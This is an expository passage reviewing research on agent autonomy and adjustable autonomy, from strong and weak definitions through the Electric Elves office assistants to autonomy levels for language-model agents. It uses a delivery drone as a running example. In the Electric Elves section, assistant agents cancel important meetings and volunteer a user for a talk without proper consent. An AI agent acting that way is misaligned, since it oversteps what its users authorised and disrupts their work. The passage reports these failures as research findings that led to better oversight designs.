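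Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe nevertheless expected the strong and weak views to converge. They thought it matters little in practice what people call autonomy, as long as agents are robust and flexible. The strong view offered better-defined mechanisms for controlling an agent, but it was less obvious how a user could operate them. They wanted future research to find ways to do this, perhaps by gently coercing agents into decisions or by using some computational equivalent of drugging or hypnosis.

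Some later work has moved in this direction. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) combines the strong view's interest in goals with the weak view's degrees, since an agent's autonomy grows with the richness of the set of goals it can pursue, whether or not it generated them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) keeps the weak view almost unchanged and defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". By that definition, the delivery drone is highly autonomous if it is designed to fly without its operator's involvement, though it still has no autonomy by Luck and colleagues' definition.

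## Autonomy as a share of control that can be measured and adjusted

The weak view suits the drone's operator better than the strong one because it treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The operator has to decide how much control to leave to the drone, and may want to take some back in bad weather.

### Shares in a decision

In *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, Barber and Martin start from the idea that an autonomous agent is free from intervention by others, but concede that no agent is completely free of it. Others can change the agent's environment, influence its beliefs, or take part in deciding how it pursues its goals. They treat freedom from the last kind of intervention as the main dimension of autonomy. They define an agent's degree of autonomy about a goal as the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by any other agent.

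A command-driven agent, which carries out what others decide, is at one end of the range. Agents that decide by consensus are in the middle, and an agent that decides alone is at the other end. Suppose the drone, its operator and the town's air traffic authority choose a route together, with equal say. Each has a third of the control. If the authority drops out, the drone's share rises to a half, and if the operator also drops out, the drone has full control.

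Unequal shares of the vote can be a misleading measure of influence. If the operator and the authority have 49 votes each, the drone has 2, and a route needs 51, any two of them can approve it. The drone's 2% therefore gives it as much influence as either of the others.

Barber and Martin judge autonomy separately for each goal, and use this to address the argument about thermostats. If people agree that a thermostat maintains the temperature by itself but doesn't choose it, they can disagree only about which goal matters more. Likewise, the drone has sole control over how to reach the clinic but no share in deciding how to serve the operator's customers, which is the purpose of the trip.

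If the operator falsely marks the north bridge as closed, Barber and Martin would count this as an intervention that influences the drone's beliefs but doesn't lower its share in choosing its route. They admit it can be hard to trace a change inside an agent to a particular intervention, especially without knowing how the agent works.

Huber's measure counts the steps of reasoning and representation between an outside influence and the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and plans, with a separate score for each. If an influence can take several paths, the shortest one counts. A drone that uses one procedure to write incoming coordinates straight into its list of goals scores 1 for goals. If it first forms a belief about what the operator wants, and a second procedure turns that belief into a goal, it scores 3. Huber reasoned that each step gives the agent a chance to reject what comes in.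 But an engineer could raise the drone's score by adding ten steps that never reject anything, and it would still accept every instruction it accepted before.

In the book's fourth chapter, Brainov and Hexmoor measure autonomy relative to the user, the environment or a group. Their approach is much like Castelfranchi and Falcone's three-place form, but it adds amounts. The drone might have a lot of autonomy relative to the operator when choosing its route, but much less relative to the environment on a windy day.

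Hexmoor also used "autonomous" in a sense that sounds almost like the opposite of "independent". *Autonomy Reconsidered* (Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, 2021) quotes his view that a device is autonomous when it "faithfully carries preferences and performs actions accordingly". On this view, the drone becomes more autonomous as it gets better at doing what its operator would want. That makes sense if autonomy is meant to save people from giving instructions, since nobody can safely leave a drone alone until it can act on their preferences.

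### Policies that limit an agent

The book's ninth chapter, "Policy-based Agent Directability", belongs to a project that Myers and Morley had described at the Seattle workshop. They defined an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it may make decisions on its own initiative. These decisions are whether to respond to a new goal or event, which of several suitable plans to use, and how to fill in the plan's details, such as the place or vehicle.

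By default, the agents could act without restriction. A supervisor could limit them with two kinds of rule. A permission requirement made an agent get approval before taking certain actions, such as abandoning a survey with a priority above 3. A consultation requirement left a decision to the supervisor, such as where to put a staging base. The supervisor could also state preferences about methods, such as keeping two helicopters in reserve for evacuations, and could change these rules and preferences while the agents were working.

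Myers and Morley tried the idea in TIGER, a prototype that gathered information after a simulated hurricane in Central America. A separate agent controlled each truck and helicopter, and a coordinator matched agents with tasks. An agent could refuse a task because it was busy with a more important one, but Myers and Morley attributed such refusals to differences in information, since all the agents were on the same side.

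The same rules would work for the drone. Its operator might require it to ask before abandoning a medicine delivery, and to consult someone about landing anywhere other than the clinic's yard. With enough rules, though, some will conflict. The drone may have to ask before landing on a roof but also have to land at once when its battery is nearly flat, and the operator may be unavailable. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, sorted such conflicts into types and proposed ways to resolve them so that agents could keep working.

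Myers and Morley assumed that their agents could already do every task without human help. Policies were meant to fit the agents' behaviour to the supervisor's wishes and bring in the supervisor's better judgement. A drone that can't recognise a safe roof presents its operator with a different problem, because it may not detect that it needs help.

### The Electric Elves

Chapter 10, "Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World", comes from a group that used its own agents at work. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the Electric Elves, a system of office assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and could volunteer its user to give a research talk.

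The hardest common decision was what to do when a user might be late for a meeting. The user usually knew best but might not answer, leaving colleagues waiting, whereas Friday could always answer but was often guessing.

In the first version, Friday learned from examples. It recorded about a dozen facts about each situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should decide such cases alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees, which are branching series of questions that end in a choice, one for choosing an action and one for choosing whether to ask the user. Early tests looked promising, but Friday waited indefinitely when it asked a question and got no reply. The researchers added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday acted alone.

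Scerri and colleagues list what went wrong once the system was running around the clock. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. It also volunteered Tambe for a talk he didn't want to give. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

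Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe concluded that a single handover of control was too rigid. They replaced it with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence in which the agent can ask someone to decide, take the decision back if no answer comes, and gain time by changing the arrangements, for example by announcing a 15-minute delay. The agent picks the sequence with the highest expected utility. For each moment when an answer might come, it takes the expected quality of the decision, subtracts the harm done by waiting until then, and multiplies the result by the probability of getting an answer at that moment. It adds up these values and the value of deciding alone if time runs out, then subtracts the harm done by any rearrangement.

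The drone could use the same rule if a crane blocked the clinic's yard and it had to choose a roof. In this invented example, the operator's choice is worth 10 and the drone's own choice is worth 6. At the end of each minute, an operator who hasn't yet answered has an even chance of doing so. Waiting lowers the value of the outcome by the square of the number of minutes, so by 1 after one minute, 4 after two and 9 after three.

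| Strategy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6 | 6 |
| Ask, then decide alone after one minute | ½ × (10 − 1) + ½ × (6 − 1) | 7 |
| Ask, then decide alone after two minutes | ½ × (10 − 1) + ¼ × (10 − 4) + ¼ × (6 − 4) | 6.5 |
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes | 10 − 6, the average cost of waiting | 4 |

The drone should ask and wait one minute. If waiting were cheaper, it should wait longer.

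For the Electric Elves, the researchers put this reasoning into a Markov decision process, a model that lists a situation's possible states, the probability of moving between them after each action, and the reward for each step. A program can use the model to calculate the best action in every state. Each meeting had 2,800 states, mostly because the model divided time so finely. Postponing the same meeting a fourth time carried an infinite penalty, which prevented a repeat of the case where a Friday agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times.

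The calculations also show why the first version failed. No strategy was reasonable in every situation, so a fixed rule would sometimes fail badly. For example, for a small meeting in which the user had an active part and was in the office, the estimated utility was 14.8 if Friday decided alone, 41.9 if it asked first and then decided, and −277 if it asked and waited indefinitely.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes without asking. After the new method replaced the decision trees, none of the four failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

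This is good evidence that the design was practical, though the designers were among the users and there was no comparison group. Some users also adapted to their agents by arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting.

The method was more complex than some decisions required. The group also auctioned its research talks, and an agent settled five of seven auctions on its own. Conditions varied so little between auctions that Scerri and colleagues could replace the decision process with three lines of code and close the auctions at nearly the same times as before.

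### Who decides when autonomy should change

A person or the agent itself has to decide whether the drone should have more or less freedom. In TIGER, the supervisor made this kind of decision and had to foresee which choices would need a person. The agent made it in the Electric Elves, where it had more information about the situation but had to judge its own competence.

In the roof example, suppose the drone rates its own choice at 9 instead of 6. Deciding immediately then seems worth 9 and asking for one minute only 8.5, so the drone never asks. Its mistake about roofs also makes it misjudge whether it needs help. An agent that can't tell when it is wrong will therefore keep control in the cases where it should give it up. The designers of the Electric Elves supplied the estimates themselves and assumed that a user who answered was always right.

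Users also wanted some control, so the researchers gave them a tool for forbidding or requiring certain actions. Some users banned meetings at lunchtime or told Friday never to act alone when they were in their offices at the time of a meeting. Friday then found the best strategy that obeyed these constraints. This seems a sensible compromise, because users know things about themselves that an agent would learn only after many mistakes. But users still have to think of the right constraint before the meeting with the director.

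Myers and Tambe, from the groups behind chapters 9 and 10, soon worked on the problem together. In *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents*, Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2003) described adjustable autonomy as choosing whether the agent, its user or another agent should make a decision at a key moment. They offered two formulations of the problem, one based on the user.

### What an agent can do and what it is free to do

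The roof example mixes how well the drone can choose a roof with whether it may choose one without asking, and people call both autonomy. Jeffrey Bradshaw, who was lead author on the book's final chapter, about human-agent teams in space, separated the two with several colleagues in a chapter of *Agents and Computational Autonomy* (2004), edited by Nickles, Rovatsos and Weiss. They called the first *self-sufficiency*, an agent's capability to take care of itself, and the second *self-directedness*, its freedom from outside control.

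The distinction between self-directedness and self-sufficiency makes much of the disagreement in "Agent Autonomy" look milder. Barber and Martin's measure, an agent's share in a decision, is one of self-directedness. Myers and Morley use policies to restrict self-directedness in agents they assume are self-sufficient. The weak view concerns whether an agent can achieve its goals without help, which is a matter of self-sufficiency, as is the drone's need for someone else's charger. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe adjust self-directedness from moment to moment, using estimates of how good the agent's decisions are. The strong view fits the distinction less neatly, because freedom to choose goals doesn't give an agent any motivation to choose them.

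Bradshaw and his colleagues described agents with nested sets of actions and rejected a single scale. For the drone, the widest set would contain everything that anyone might do about the delivery. The drone can perform some of those actions, and fewer without help. The operator permits some actions and requires others. The drone's abilities and permissions needn't match. It may be allowed to land on a roof that it can't recognise, but not to cross a park that it could cross easily. A single score would combine ability and permission, so the operator couldn't tell from it whether to expand the drone's abilities with a new camera or its permissions with a new policy.

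*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) uses the two dimensions, ability and freedom, to describe problems in teams. An agent with little of either is a burden. People overtrust an agent that has more freedom than ability and underuse one that has more ability than freedom. An agent with plenty of both can still be opaque, meaning its teammates don't know what it is doing or will do next.

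They tested this in a computer game with 24 students at Delft University of Technology. A student and a software agent each moved a figure between nine rooms, collecting coloured blocks and delivering them in a set order. Neither could see the other or look into other rooms. Every student played at four levels of agent autonomy. At the lowest, the student ordered each movement. At the highest, the student told the agent to achieve the goal and it did the rest by itself. The agent was competent at every level, but reported only when it had finished a task.

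As the agent's autonomy rose, the students found it less demanding and gave it fewer commands. They also found it harder to know what the agent was doing. At the highest level, the two players carried the same colour at the same time more often, and the agent got in the student's way far more often.

Whether the teams did worse overall is less clear. Average completion times rose at the highest level, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers also point out that 83% of the students were not at their fastest with the most autonomous agent, but with four levels one would expect 75% even if the level made no difference. The experiment also deliberately left out any means of coordinating, so a drone that announced its plans might not cause the same trouble. The results do support the narrower claim that giving an agent more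 freedom can create coordination problems even when the agent makes no mistakes.

### Counting successes

Goodrich and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers had produced many definitions of autonomy over thirty years, and they added one based on the algorithms an agent can perform. They drew on the earlier debate, citing Bradshaw's two dimensions and a definition from Barber's group. The definition they quoted from Barber's group was absolute, but Barber and Martin had treated it as a step toward one that allowed for degrees of autonomy.

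Under the new definition, an agent's *behavior potential* is everything that could happen when it runs its program from any starting state within a time limit. Its *success potential* is the part of its behavior potential that reaches a goal. *Fulfillment* is the size of the success potential divided by the size of the behavior potential, and indicates how little help the agent needs. If 80 of the drone's 100 possible flights reached the clinic, its fulfillment would be 0.8. A thermostat with a powerful enough air conditioner scores a perfect 1 at keeping a room cool, although it can do very little.

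One agent has a higher level of autonomy than another if it succeeds in every case where the other does, and in some others too. Often, neither of two agents meets this condition, so they can't be ranked. Goodrich and colleagues simulated three programs for a robot crossing a grid, in a world where the robot moved in its intended direction only 40% of the time. They gave each program 50 trials. The first succeeded wherever the second did, and in other trials too, so it ranked higher. The third reached the goal only twice, but one of those successes was in a trial where the other two failed, so the first doesn't rank above it despite succeeding far more often. Goodrich and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem counter-intuitive. Such cases are a principled reason to do without a single scale, but an operator choosing between two drones would surely not consider them incomparable because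 of one lucky flight.

Goodrich and colleagues depart further from the book in how they treat help. If an operator's advice lets the drone reach places it couldn't reach before, its success potential grows, and so, by their definition, does its level of autonomy. For Barber and Martin, an operator who joins in choosing the route lowers the drone's autonomy. Goodrich and colleagues do recognize that an operator who is busy advising a drone has less attention for other work, so a team may do better with a somewhat less capable drone that seldom asks for advice.

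### Levels for language-model agents

According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, most researchers who study how people work with robots use a simpler definition of autonomy, the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention by a human operator. The same idea has carried over to agents built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

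Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank AI agents by what is left for the user to do. The user is an operator at the first level, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. The middle of this scale closely resembles Myers and Morley's rules from 2001, in which a consultation requirement makes the supervisor a consultant and a permission requirement makes the supervisor an approver. The two schemes may be alike simply because they address similar problems.

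Feng, McDonald and Zhang also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, which is close to Bradshaw's distinction. A very capable agent can have a low level of autonomy because its developer makes it ask before each step.

Assigning an agent a single level of autonomy does not judge each goal separately, as Barber and Martin do. The person who sends the drone to the clinic is an operator when choosing the destination, an observer while the drone navigates the streets, and an approver if the drone has to ask before landing on a roof.
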